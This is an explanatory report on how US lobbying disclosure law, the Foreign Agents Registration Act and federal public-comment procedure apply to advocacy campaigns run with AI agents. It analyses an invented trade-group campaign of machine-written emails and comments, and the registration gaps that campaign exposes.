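# Disclosure and registration rules for AI agents that advocate to governments

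## What disclosure rules ask, and what an AI system does in an advocacy campaign

Disclosure and registration rules for advocacy require people who try to influence a government to say who they are, whom they act for and who pays them. The two main federal examples in the United States are the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which covers paid lobbying of Congress and the executive branch, and the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which covers work for foreign governments, companies and other foreign interests. A third law, the public-comment procedure of 1946, lets anyone write to a federal agency about a regulation it proposes and requires almost no disclosure. Legislators wrote all three with human advocates in mind. Software can now choose an official, write a letter to them and send it, so it is unclear how well these rules still work.

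### Three channels of influence

A company that dislikes a bill can pay someone to talk to the congressional staff who are drafting it. This is direct lobbying, and Congress gave its reasons for regulating it in the findings at the start of the 1995 Act, now in the U.S. Code. Congress found that representative government requires public awareness of what paid lobbyists do to influence decisions, and that earlier statutes had failed because of unclear language, weak enforcement and a lack of guidance on who had to register. The committee report on the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995), pairs disclosure with protection of the constitutional right to petition the government. The Act therefore puts names on a public record rather than limiting lobbying. The most important name is that of the client, which is whoever pays another to lobby on its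 behalf. When a trade association hires the lobbyist, the client is the association, not its member companies.

Federal lobbying reports are far from complete. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of Donald Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), but the reports largely leave out paid grassroots lobbying (urging members of the public to contact officials), public relations work, influencers and former lawmakers' strategic advice to clients. These gaps predate AI systems, and a campaign that relies on software can go unreported for reasons unrelated to the software.

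The second channel is work for a foreign principal, meaning a foreign government, party, company, organization or person for whom someone acts. The 1938 law began as a measure against propaganda, but revisions in 1942, 1966 and 1995 turned it toward foreign advocacy and lobbying (Straus, 2020, *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*). Its statement of purpose is still based on the idea that people need to know the source of a message to judge it. They are to "appraise" agents' "statements and actions in light of their associations and activities" (U.S. Congress, 1938, *Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938*). Both laws exist to reveal the principal, the party for whom the advocacy is done and who usually pays for it. Each has its own tests for who must register, which the next two sections cover.

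Public comment serves a different purpose, which is to give an agency knowledge it lacks before a rule takes effect. An agency writing a rule on mine ventilation, for example, knows less about some mines than the people who run them or work in them. A good argument is useful whoever makes it, so the law has traditionally not required commenters to say who wrote the text. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2019 that commenters need not disclose their identity and agencies need not verify it. On the main federal comment website and on two agencies' own sites, a person could file as "Anonymous Anonymous" or type a single letter into each required field, according to a report quoted in Federal Times' *how government lags in the whos who of public comments* (2019).

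### Notice and comment under section 553

The procedure comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code. The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, giving its legal authority and either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It must then give "interested persons" an opportunity to submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the relevant material, it adopts the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Exceptions include military and foreign affairs, grants and contracts, interpretive rules, and cases where the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure.

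That text does not require the agency to respond to comments. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that this duty came from the courts. For decades, judges treated a failure to answer an important objection as a sign that the rule was arbitrary. In 2015, the Supreme Court in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* described the duty to consider and respond to significant comments as part of the procedure itself.

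A significant comment is harder to define. Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may ignore points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. Levin describes two appeals courts that disagreed about whether the Treasury owed a fuller answer to the same comment, a land conservancy's objection to a tax regulation. In 2024 the Supreme Court temporarily blocked a federal air-pollution plan because the agency had not given a reasoned reply to one objection. Four justices dissented, saying that only one comment in a large record had raised the objection, and ambiguously at best.

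A single comment can therefore stall a rule, but an agency has no duty to change one because a million people signed a petition. In *The Harmful Public Misperception that Rulemaking is a Plebiscite*, a 2021 statement to the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Pierce argues that comments that merely declare support or opposition have no value to the decision. He says their number is not a reliable measure of public opinion and, worse, that they bury the submissions that contain evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021) rejects this as a "broadside attack". It argues that the waves of comments show a public eager to take part in government, and that the reminder that rulemaking is no plebiscite is a red herring, since a count can inform a decision without settling it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a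 middle course in which agencies would count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but would not treat each copy as independent technical evidence.

How much a false name matters depends on which of these views an agency takes. If numbers carry no weight, 20,000 invented supporters waste the agency's time and wrong the people whose names appear, but they should not affect the rule. If the agency gives numbers even a little weight as a measure of public concern, invented supporters distort that measure. Both camps want the fakes out of the docket (the official file of a rulemaking), but they disagree about whether the number of real supporters should count for anything.

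In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies. They could link only about 18% of all comments to a reply. When they grouped identical and nearly identical comments, the share of groups with a reply ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. This is consistent with officials answering arguments rather than individual copies, although the Federal Communications Commission alone accounts for 30.6 million of the comments and heavily influences the 18% figure. Agencies took wording directly from 26% of the comments that the researchers matched to newly added provisions of final rules, and from 11% of those matched to modified provisions.

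Those figures suggest two uses for software. An advocate can use it to produce a large number of comments, which the law mostly discounts, or to produce many distinct, well-supported objections, each of which the agency may have to answer. Levin notes an existing complaint that well-funded groups bombard agencies with comments for strategic advantage, and the second use would make that cheaper.

### Drafting, targeting and delivery

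An AI agent here means an AI system that carries out a task of several steps with little human direction. This differs from the older legal sense of "agent", a person who acts for a principal, which is the sense used in the 1938 Act's term "foreign agents". Wilson wrote in 2026 in *Keeping Pace*, a newsletter for congressional staff, that lobbyists and advocacy organizations already use AI agents for constituent outreach, policy monitoring and legislative tracking. Wilson gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is.

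An AI system can take over any of three tasks in a campaign: drafting the message, targeting it and delivering it. Targeting means choosing who should receive the message and which argument is likely to appeal to them, for example by finding out which committee aide handles the bill or which agency has an open docket. Delivery means sending the email or filing the comment. A person who asks a chatbot for a letter, edits it and mails it to her senator uses the software only for drafting. An ordinary bulk-mail program delivers letters without drafting them.

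The distinction matters because some of these tasks carry more legal duties than others. Advocates have always been free to sign what others wrote, and the three regimes do little to regulate ghostwriting. Targeting leaves hardly any public trace, whether a consultant or a program does it. The lobbying statute focuses on delivery, because it defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official on a client's behalf. A human lobbyist used to perform all three tasks or at least oversee them, so a rule aimed at the contact also covered the person who had planned it. When an AI agent sends the message, that rule may not reach whoever planned the contact.

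Three parties also need separate names. The AI system produces and sends the messages. The operator is the person or firm that runs it in the campaign. The principal is the party on whose behalf it runs. One company can be both operator and principal if it uses its own software to advocate to its regulator. The developer of the underlying model may be another company that doesn't know about the campaign.

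Of these, only the operator and the principal can owe a legal duty, because only they are legal persons. A "person" in a statute need not be human. The 1938 Act defines the word to include an individual, partnership, association, corporation, organization or "any other combination of individuals", so a company can register or break the law in its own name. The word "include" leaves the list open, but software is not on it, and every entry is a human being or a group of human beings. The ordinary legal approach is to treat software as a tool and attribute what it sends to whoever uses it, much as a letter is attributed to its sender and not to the printer. This means someone is always responsible for the message. The approach works less well where a rule depends on what a human being did, such as the hours an employee spent or the officials she contacted, because an automated campaign may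 involve very little human activity to measure.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) distinguishes three things that debates about public comment tend to confuse. In a mass comment campaign, an organization arranges for large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. A computer-generated comment is one whose content comes from software rather than a person. A falsely attributed comment appears under the name of someone who did not submit it, and this report also uses the term for comments submitted under invented names.

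Any of these can occur alone. If 5,000 members of a conservation group each send in the same letter, written by a staff member, that is a mass campaign with real people and no AI. A rancher who has a chatbot write her only comment and files it under her own name has submitted a computer-generated comment that is neither part of a mass campaign nor falsely attributed. A man who writes one comment himself and signs it with his neighbor's name has submitted a falsely attributed comment that was not computer-generated.

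Mass campaigns are a normal part of American advocacy. *Public Pressure*, a study of who mobilizes commenters, traces over 80% of public comments to 100 organizations. False attribution, by contrast, can raise questions of criminal law. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that when the GAO wrote to people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten agencies, between 5% and 30% of them, depending on the agency, said they had not made the comment. Most comments at eight of the agencies had no email address, so the GAO could not survey the people who submitted them.

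Section 553 gives the right to comment to "interested persons", which, as the Administrative Conference report points out, raises a question about computer-generated comments. Software is not an interested person, but the trade group or citizen using it usually is, and the simplest reading is that the comment is theirs. On that reading, if a single company generates 20,000 comments, they are the views of one interested person, however many names appear on them.

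*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), an article that grew out of the same project, concluded that none of this amounted to a crisis and found no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. Its interviews with agency staff date from 2020, before capable text generators were in general use. Near-identical wording used to reveal a campaign, and the grouping method that Spangher and colleagues used still relies on overlap in wording. But a language model can make the same argument in 20,000 different ways. Such comments would not be "mass" comments under the usual definition, and a tool that searches for near-duplicates could miss them.

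At least seven federal agencies also report using AI tools to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, warns that if software both drafts and answers the comments, the procedure could become a pretense in which no official thinks about the objections. A rule that identified every commenter would not prevent this.

### An invented campaign

The following case is fictional, and later sections apply each set of rules to it. A trade group opposes a proposed federal regulation. It pays a software firm $60,000 for one quarter's work. The firm's AI agents email 400 congressional staff members to argue against the regulation, and they file 20,000 comments with the agency under names from a contact list. The agents draft, target and deliver the emails and comments. One employee of the firm supervises them and spends 100 hours on this client during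 the quarter, 10 of them on the emails.

The trade group is the principal and the firm is the operator. The price is about $3 a message. Ten hours for 400 emails allows 90 seconds each, enough to skim a short letter. If the employee spent the other 90 hours on the comments, she would have 16 seconds for each one, so most reach the agency without anyone having read them properly.

The comments are computer-generated. They may also be falsely attributed, depending on whether the people on the list approved the text and the use of their names. The agency cannot tell this from the docket. Whether the comments count as a mass campaign depends on how much the agents vary the wording.

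In a variant, the client is a state-owned company based abroad. The price, the messages and the employee's hours all stay the same.

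## The Lobbying Disclosure Act and contacts made by software

The 1995 Act requires firms and organizations to register if they have a lobbyist on staff. It does not require them to register individual messages or campaigns. The Act defines a lobbyist as a person who spends a certain share of their time on lobbying. In the hypothetical campaign, the firm's duty to register therefore depends more on how much of the quarter one supervisor spends lobbying than on the 400 emails its software sends to congressional staff.

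### From client to registration

The Act's definitions build on one another, and the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* gives them in full. The trade group is the client in the invented campaign. A company whose own employees lobby for it is both a client and an employer.

The Act applies only to contacts with a "covered official." In Congress, this means members, their staff, and the staff of committees and party leaders. The definition is much narrower in the executive branch, where it covers the President, the Executive Office of the President, the five top pay levels of political appointees, generals and admirals, and appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Most career civil servants are not covered. All 400 recipients in the invented campaign work for Congress, so all of them are covered. If the agents had instead written to 400 career specialists at the agency drafting the rule,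 the Act would not have applied to the emails.

A lobbying contact is an oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about federal legislation, a regulation, a government program or contract, or a nomination that needs Senate approval. The statute expressly includes electronic communications and lists 19 exceptions. The definition depends on the recipient, the client and the subject, and does not require a person to compose the text. Emails sent for a client urging congressional staff to oppose a proposed regulation therefore fit the definition even if software wrote them.

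The definition of a lobbyist is more likely to put an automated campaign outside the Act. A lobbyist is "any individual" whom a client employs or retains, for pay, for services that include more than one lobbying contact. The definition excludes anyone whose lobbying activities take up less than 20 percent of the time they spend on services for that client over three months. Elsewhere the Act uses a wider term, "person or entity", which includes corporations, firms and associations. Congress did not use that term here, so neither the software firm nor its software can be a lobbyist.

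A lobbying firm is a person or entity with at least one employee who is a lobbyist for an outside client. The U.S. Code requires registration within 45 days after a lobbyist first makes a lobbying contact or is hired to make one, whichever comes first. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the filings, starts the 45 days at the second contact if no one initially planned more than one.

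The last test for registration is money. A lobbying firm need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists need not register if it spends $16,000 or less. These amounts rose with inflation in January 2025, from $3,000 and $14,000. They only exempt small operations, so a large fee does not by itself require anyone to register. According to Inside Political Law's *LDA's Registration Thresholds Increase for Lobbyist Employers and Lobbying Firms* (2025), the contact and time tests usually decide who has to register.

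An example in the guidance shows how strictly the time test applies. A law firm has two lawyers working for one client. The first makes some lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying. The second spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, even if the client pays it more than $3,500 for lobbying. Paid lobbying can therefore stay out of the public record even when no software is involved.

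### The supervisor's 100 hours

In the hypothetical campaign, the supervisor spends 10 of her 100 hours on the emails, half of the 20 percent that the test requires. If those are her only hours of lobbying activity, the firm has no lobbyist and no duty to register, despite 400 contacts and a $60,000 fee. The AI agents' running time does not count because the test measures an individual's time.

Those 10 hours may be too low, because "lobbying activities" include contacts and also planning, research and other background work that is intended, at the time it is done, for use in contacts. Suppose the supervisor spent 10 of her other 90 hours studying the regulation and choosing arguments that she meant the agents to use in both the emails and the comments. Those hours also count as preparation for the emails, which brings her total to 20.

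The Secretary and Clerk go further and say that a communication exempt from the definition of a contact still counts as a lobbying activity if it supports one that is not exempt. Their example is a call to ask about the status of a bill, to prepare for a later attempt to persuade. Comments to an agency could count in the same way. If the emails point congressional staff to thousands of objections in the docket, and the firm filed the comments partly for that purpose, all 100 hours might count.

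| What counts as lobbying activity | Hours out of 100 | Does she meet the time test? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the emails only | 10 | No |
| The emails and 10 hours of shared research | 20 | Yes, exactly |
| The emails and all work on the comments | 100 | Yes |

The answer depends on what the supervisor intended while she worked, and few people outside the firm could know that. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) notes that lobbyists have no duty to create or keep records supporting their reports. In practice, the firm would classify its own hours and would have an obvious reason to prefer the first row.

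Automation affects the result because it reduces the hours spent on lobbying but not the hours spent on other work. If a person had written each of the 400 emails herself, at 15 minutes each, she would have spent 100 hours on them. With the same 90 hours spent on comments, lobbying would have taken up 53 percent of her time, and she would clearly have met the test.

But the test is a ratio, so a small number of hours can still be a large share. If the trade group had bought only the emails, the supervisor would have spent all 10 of her hours on lobbying, or 100 percent. To stay below the threshold with 10 hours of lobbying, she has to do more than 40 hours of other work for the same client. The supervisor of an automated campaign can therefore stay below the threshold most easily when her firm also sells the client other services, such as public relations, software support or comments to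 agencies.

The fee also has to be divided, because the $3,500 threshold applies only to income from lobbying and the contract covers comments too. Dividing the $60,000 in proportion to the supervisor's hours assigns $6,000 to the emails, which is above the threshold, while dividing it in proportion to the number of messages assigns them about $1,200, which is below. A firm that could not avoid registration based on hours might therefore try to avoid it based on income, although a split by message would be hard to defend if the emails took more effort than the comments.

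### Who makes a contact that software sends?

Even 100 hours of work would not make the supervisor a lobbyist unless her services included more than one lobbying contact. The Secretary and Clerk ask whether she "makes" the contacts. The firm could compare her to the second lawyer in their example, who did preparatory work but never contacted anyone. On that argument, the software makes the contacts that the supervisor prepares, so no human at the firm can be a lobbyist. The firm could then send 40,000 emails, or devote all its employees' time to the campaign, without having to register or report.

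The comparison between the law firm and the software firm is weak. In the law firm, another person made the contacts, and the question was how to count two people who had divided the work, whereas the software firm has no second person. A lobbyist who schedules an email for midnight has still sent it, even though a program delivers it. The statute also refers to "services that include more than one lobbying contact", which describes what the client is paying for, not who sends each message. The better view is that a person who directs software to write to officials is making those contacts.

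That view becomes harder to apply as the person does less. If the supervisor reads and approves every email, the emails are hers. But if she sets a goal, the agents choose the recipients and arguments, and she checks only a sample, it is hard to say that she personally contacted a staff member whose name she never saw. The firm certainly contacted that staff member, but the firm is not an individual. Several employees might also share the supervision, so that each handles few emails or spends little time on lobbying.

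The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House can't settle whether the Act covers messages that software plans and sends. They have no power to write substantive regulations or issue definitive opinions, and their guidance does not bind the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, which enforces the Act. A court could decide the question if that office brought a case. Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people notice of what it forbids, and a defendant in a criminal prosecution could reasonably argue that the Act fails to do so because it doesn't mention such messages.

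### What a filing would reveal

A firm that registers must name its client, its lobbyists and certain organizations that help pay for and direct the lobbying. Each quarter it files an LD-2 report that lists the client, the individuals who lobbied, codes for the general issues, a description of the specific issues, the houses of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and its lobbying income, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The firm and its lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

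No item on that list would reveal the use of AI. The report would name the trade group and the supervisor, give the regulation as the issue, mark the House and Senate as contacted, and state a sum. It would not show how many messages the firm sent, which staff members received them or what they contained, so 400 machine-written emails can result in the same filing as four in-person conversations.

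The trade group might have to report what it paid for the emails even if the software firm files nothing. If the group has a lobbyist of its own and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in the quarter, it must register and report its total lobbying expenses. The Secretary and Clerk interpret this to include payments to outside firms, whether or not those firms have to register. In one of their examples, an association that spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000 has to register because the total is $17,000. The trade group would report only a total, so the payment for the emails would not be listed separately. The gap in disclosure is widest for clients that have no lobbyist of their own and buy the whole campaign from outside.

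The emails themselves have to disclose very little. Someone who lobbies an official by phone or in person must, if asked, name the client and say whether they are registered. Written contacts have to disclose only foreign interests, so a message for the state-owned company would have to name it as the client, but the trade group's 400 emails would not have to mention the trade group. Neither rule requires telling the official that software wrote the message.

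### Why the 20,000 comments do not count

Two of the 19 exceptions exclude the comments from the definition of a contact. One covers responses to a Federal Register notice that are sent to the official designated in the notice. The other covers written comments filed in a public proceeding. A comment on a proposed rule ordinarily falls under both. This is true whether the firm files one comment or 20,000, and regardless of how much the trade group pays for them.

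The exceptions depend on how a communication is made, not on what it argues. If the firm's agents privately emailed one of the comments to a political appointee at the agency, the email would be a lobbying contact because it would reach a covered official outside the public record.

A sensible reason for this is that a comment in a docket is already public. But the docket may not show who paid for the comment, which a lobbying report would. When a firm files comments under other people's names, the record is misleading as well as incomplete.

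### *Harriss* and the line around direct lobbying

Grassroots lobbying is the other large exclusion. The Act covers communications to officials on behalf of a client, so it does not cover a citizen who sees an advertisement and writes to her senator on her own behalf. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a company that wants a highway bypass. It hires one firm to help prepare a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements asking residents to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of the plan but not the advertising fees. Some organizations choose to report under tax-law definitions, which include grassroots spending.

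A firm's AI agent could find sympathetic constituents, write each of them a different letter and ask them to send it. If they agree and send the letters as their own, this is grassroots lobbying, and the Act does not cover the payment for it. If the firm sends the letters under their names without asking, that exclusion should not apply, because the messages then come from the firm on behalf of its client.

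The distinction between direct and grassroots lobbying comes largely from *United States v. Harriss*, a 1954 decision on the earlier Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946. The government had charged several people and a Texas corporation, the National Farm Committee, with failing to register or to report money meant to influence farm-price legislation. Some of the money paid for people to speak to members of Congress in person. Most of the rest funded a campaign to get interested groups and individuals to write letters. The trial court held the statute unconstitutional and dismissed the charges.

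The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, but it upheld the statute by reading it narrowly. A person had to report only if she solicited, collected or received money, one of the main purposes of the person or the money was to influence legislation, and the intended method was direct communication with members of Congress. The Court held that the statute, read this way, did not violate the First Amendment. It reasoned that legislators could not be expected to investigate every pressure on them, and that Congress had prohibited nothing and wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much".

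*The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy, Chapter 6* recounts that two justices objected that the majority had rewritten the law to uphold it. The same article notes that the Court later described *Harriss* as a case about "limited disclosure requirements for lobbyists", which makes it uncertain support for anything broader. But the *Harriss* opinion also listed "an artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the direct pressures that Congress wanted to expose. Supporters of grassroots disclosure can therefore argue that at least some organized letter-writing is close enough to lobbying to regulate.

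The 1946 statute applied to any "person", including a corporation, that took money for the purpose of influencing legislation, regardless of what share of an employee's time went on lobbying. A firm that took money to have AI agents write to members of Congress about a bill might have fallen under it even without a human lobbyist. The invented campaign would not have, because it concerns a regulation. The present statute, the 1995 Act, extended disclosure to congressional staff, executive officials and regulations, but also tied registration to an individual's hours.

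### The 2007 attempt to cover paid grassroots campaigns

In 2007, Congress came close to requiring disclosure of paid grassroots lobbying. Section 220 of S. 1, a Senate ethics bill, would have covered firms hired to stimulate grassroots lobbying once they received or spent at least $25,000 on it in a quarter. The provision was a response to astroturfing, the practice of making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion.

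Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, a former lobbyist, moved to strike the section. He argued in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2007) that a person who spent some money organizing neighbors to write to Congress could face a $200,000 fine for a paperwork mistake. He had letters from groups that seldom agree, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the National Right to Life Committee. The ACLU argued that small organizations might stay silent rather than take the risk, and that Congress had little evidence of a problem that needed regulating. It also thought that, under the section's wording, a single well-paid employee of an advocacy group might count as a "grassroots lobbying firm".

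The Center for Effective Government described "widely differing interpretations" of who would have to report under the section, with the Congressional Research Service reading the language differently from the sponsors' stated intent. The Senate struck the section on January 18, 2007, by 55 votes to 43, and passed the bill the same day by 96 to 2, according to an archived voting list, *My Vote Record*. The law enacted later that year contained no grassroots disclosure requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying*.

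Bennett also made the practical argument that congressional offices did not need the law because they could recognize a fake campaign "in about 3 nanoseconds". The letters were identical, he said, and some came with a note from the sender admitting that an organization had asked her to send it. In one office where he had worked, the staff put such mail in a separate sack and threw it away. His argument was reasonable for postcards and form letters, but it is much less persuasive now that a language model can word every letter differently. The constitutional objections are as strong as they were because they do not depend on how the letters look.

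Section 220 would not clearly have covered the invented campaign either. The $60,000 fee is above its threshold, but the bill defined grassroots lobbying as the "voluntary efforts" of members of the public to communicate their own views. The definition could fit if the firm asked the people on its contact list to comment and they agreed. If the firm used their names without asking, they made no effort, so it would have had a better argument that the law did not apply, even though its conduct was more dishonest.

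Many states have gone further than Congress. Hawaii's definition of lobbying includes soliciting others to communicate with officials. New York's rules cover paid appeals that take a position on a government action and urge the public to contact officials about it. The Institute for Justice's *Mowing Down the Grassroots* (2010) counted at least 36 states whose lobbying laws covered grassroots efforts. The institute litigates against these laws, so although it had no reason to welcome a high count, it did have a reason to stress how far the laws could reach.

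An Institute for Justice lawsuit left the constitutional question unsettled. Two activist groups challenged Washington State's grassroots lobbying law, and a trial court upheld it. In 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the groups had not clearly shown that they planned to do anything the law covered. The appeals court also ordered the trial court to vacate its ruling, so later challengers can start afresh, according to the institute's *Many Cultures, One Message et al. v. Clements*.

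A state law that covers solicitation removes one of the two exclusions that help the hypothetical campaign, but it may not help determine who is acting when software does the soliciting. That depends on whether the state bases registration on a person's hours, on spending or on both. A spending test is easier to apply to an automated campaign because the software firm still bills its client.

### Enforcement

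The GAO audits compliance with the 1995 Act every year, and its report of June 30, 2026 was the nineteenth. Lobbyists who file generally have evidence for what they report. From a random sample of 101 of more than 71,000 quarterly reports, the GAO estimated that lobbyists had documents supporting the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports and the names of all the individual lobbyists in 80 percent. About 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly that a lobbyist had once held a covered government job.

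When a registered lobbyist misses a report, the Secretary of the Senate or the Clerk of the House writes to her. If she does not respond adequately within 60 days, they refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office. That office received 12,391 referrals for the filing years 2016 through 2025. By December 2025, lobbyists had filed the missing reports in about 46 percent of these cases. Many of the rest concern people who have left the firm, and officials say they cannot locate the lobbyist in roughly a tenth of all referrals.

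Violations of the Act carry civil penalties of up to $200,000 each and criminal penalties of up to five years in prison. Officials at the office that enforces the Act reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under it in 2025. The "enforcement actions" in the GAO's figures include emails, letters and phone calls. The office has one full-time compliance coordinator and three paralegals who work on the Act part time, and its full-time civil investigator retired in 2025. Its officials told the GAO that their powers and resources were adequate.

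The referral system and the GAO's audit may be adequate for chasing late paperwork, but they are not designed to find unregistered lobbyists. A referral begins with a missing report, and only a registered firm has to file one. The GAO's mandate does not require it to look for people who never registered, and it did not look for them. If the software firm in the invented campaign decided that its 10 percent fell below the 20 percent threshold and filed nothing, neither the referral system nor the audit would probably detect it. Someone would have to complain, perhaps a congressional aide who wondered where the emails came from.

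### The two bills the Senate passed in December 2025

On December 16, 2025, the Senate passed two bills that would amend the Act, both about foreign influence. The first, the *Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act* (S. 856, 2025), would make registrants name any foreign government or foreign political party, other than the client, that takes part in directing, planning, supervising or controlling their lobbying. Registrants already have to name foreign entities that own at least 20 percent of the client, or that finance or control its activities "in whole or major part". The bill would remove the "in whole or major part" qualification for governments and parties. In the foreign variant of the invented campaign, the registrant would have to name a ministry that helped plan the emails, even if the ministry paid nothing and had only a minor role.

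The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act* (S. 865, 2025) would require registrants to state whether they are using the exemption that lets some lobbyists for foreign clients register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 instead of as foreign agents. The lobbying form does not currently require that statement, which makes it harder for officials to see who is relying on the exemption.

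Senate passage is a weak predictor of whether either bill will become law. The Senate had passed substantially identical bills in each of the two previous Congresses, according to Kelner (2026) in *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports*. He reported in January 2026 that the House versions had gained no new cosponsors and that no committee had taken them up for amendment. By mid-2026 both Senate bills were held at the desk in the House, meaning they had arrived but gone no further, according to WTFVote's *Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act* and *Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act*. They will lapse if the House does not pass them before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

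Neither bill mentions AI or changes the definition of a lobbyist. Each would add a line to a registration form that the firm in the hypothetical campaign may never have to file.

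## The Foreign Agents Registration Act and AI used for foreign clients

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) has no time test or minimum fee, so it can cover an automated campaign that stays off the lobbying register because it takes little staff time or earns a small fee. A software firm that writes to Congress at a foreign client's request is a foreign agent unless an exemption applies, even if its only human supervisor spends ten minutes on the job. But many foreign companies can use an exemption. The label that the Act requires may also disappear when a chatbot repeats the material. If a foreign government runs the whole campaign from abroad, there may be nobody in the United States to register.

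### Who must register

Section 611 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code defines an agent by both a relationship and an activity. The relationship exists when a "person" works for a foreign principal as its agent, representative or employee, or acts at the principal's order or request or under its direction or control. Almost anyone outside the United States can be a principal, as can an organization with its legal home or main office abroad. Barry (2026) points out in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* that this relationship is much broader than the ordinary legal idea of agency. It also extends down a chain of contractors, because it covers people who take instructions from an intermediary that a foreign principal directs or largely finances.

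The person must also do one of four things within the United States in the principal's interests:

- engage in "political activities", meaning anything the person intends or believes will influence officials or any section of the public on US policy, or on a foreign government's interests or relations;
- act as a public relations counsel, publicity agent, information-service employee or political consultant;
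- solicit, collect or hand out money or other things of value;
- represent the principal before a federal agency or official.

The law firm Covington's guide *The Foreign Agents Registration Act ("FARA")* (2018, updated March 2026) says that the duty to register can arise without a written contract, a fee or a government client, and that a single meeting with an official might be enough. The Justice Department, which administers the Act, has said that it looks for evidence of "tasking" by the foreign principal. A contract and a payment are strong evidence, but the word "request" in the Act can cover much less formal arrangements.

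### Registration, filing and labels

An agent must register within ten days of taking on the role and before starting work. The registration includes a copy of the contract and describes the money and planned activities, and the agent must update it every six months. Employees who work for the client usually file their own short forms. These filings disclose far more than a lobbying report does, especially because the contract becomes public.

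The agent must also put a "conspicuous statement" on informational materials, naming itself and the foreign principal and saying that the Justice Department has more information. According to Barry, this requirement also covers social media posts and text messages, and a website's label can go on the home page, in a running header or footer, or on an "About Us" page. The agent must send copies to the Justice Department within 48 hours if the material is in print or is meant to circulate among two or more people.

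Under that last condition, a firm whose software writes each message afresh could argue that an email composed for one congressional aide is not meant to circulate, so the firm need not file a copy. The labelling duty has no such condition. It applies to anyone who "causes" the material to be transmitted, so a firm cannot avoid it by having a program send the material. A separate provision requires agents who send certain advocacy to federal officials to state that they are registered.

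The statute does not define "informational materials", and its provision on officials still uses "political propaganda", a term Congress replaced elsewhere in the statute in 1995. A 2025 Senate amendment would have defined the first term and replaced the second, but the defense law Congress passed that December omitted it, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review.

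### The main exemptions

The Act exempts ordinary business that is private and nonpolitical, so a firm that writes product descriptions for a foreign shoe company does not have to register. The exemption is narrow because the Act defines any attempt to influence US policy as political.

A second commercial exemption, from Justice Department regulations, does cover political activity. Someone can lobby for a foreign corporation without registering if the work directly furthers the corporation's genuine commercial operations. A company wholly owned by a foreign government can also use this exemption, unless the government directs the activity or the activity directly promotes the government's public or political interests. Covington describes a 2018 advisory opinion in which the department treated efforts to make a foreign state bank a more suitable partner for US banks as promoting the foreign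 government's interests. It is therefore hard to predict where the department will draw the line between a state-owned company's business and its owner's policy.

Agents of private foreign clients may instead register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 if they do at least some lobbying. Agents cannot use this option if a foreign government or political party is the client or the principal beneficiary of the work. Many agents prefer it because the reports are shorter and carry less stigma.

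Lawyers are exempt when they represent a foreign client in court or in certain official proceedings, but ordinary policy advocacy does not qualify just because a lawyer does it. Scholars, scientists and artists are exempt only while they avoid political activities. In 2024 the Justice Department refused this exemption to a US medical practitioner whom a foreign government had appointed to represent it at medical conferences, because the work included advocating for health spending.

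### The invented campaign with a state-owned client

In the foreign version of the invented campaign, the state-owned client is a foreign principal, and the American software firm acts at its request. By sending the 400 emails to congressional staff, the firm engages in political activities and represents the client before officials. The 20,000 comments are also political activities because they are meant to influence an agency. FARA's definition of political activities has no exclusion for comments in a public docket, unlike the lobbying law's definition of a contact.

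The firm is the agent under FARA even though its software wrote the text. FARA applies to companies as well as individuals, unlike the lobbying law's definition of a lobbyist, so the firm's status does not depend on how it divides the work between employees and software. The supervisor may have to file a short form in her own name, but the AI agents have no form to file, so a highly automated campaign will put fewer names on the record than a traditional one with the same output.

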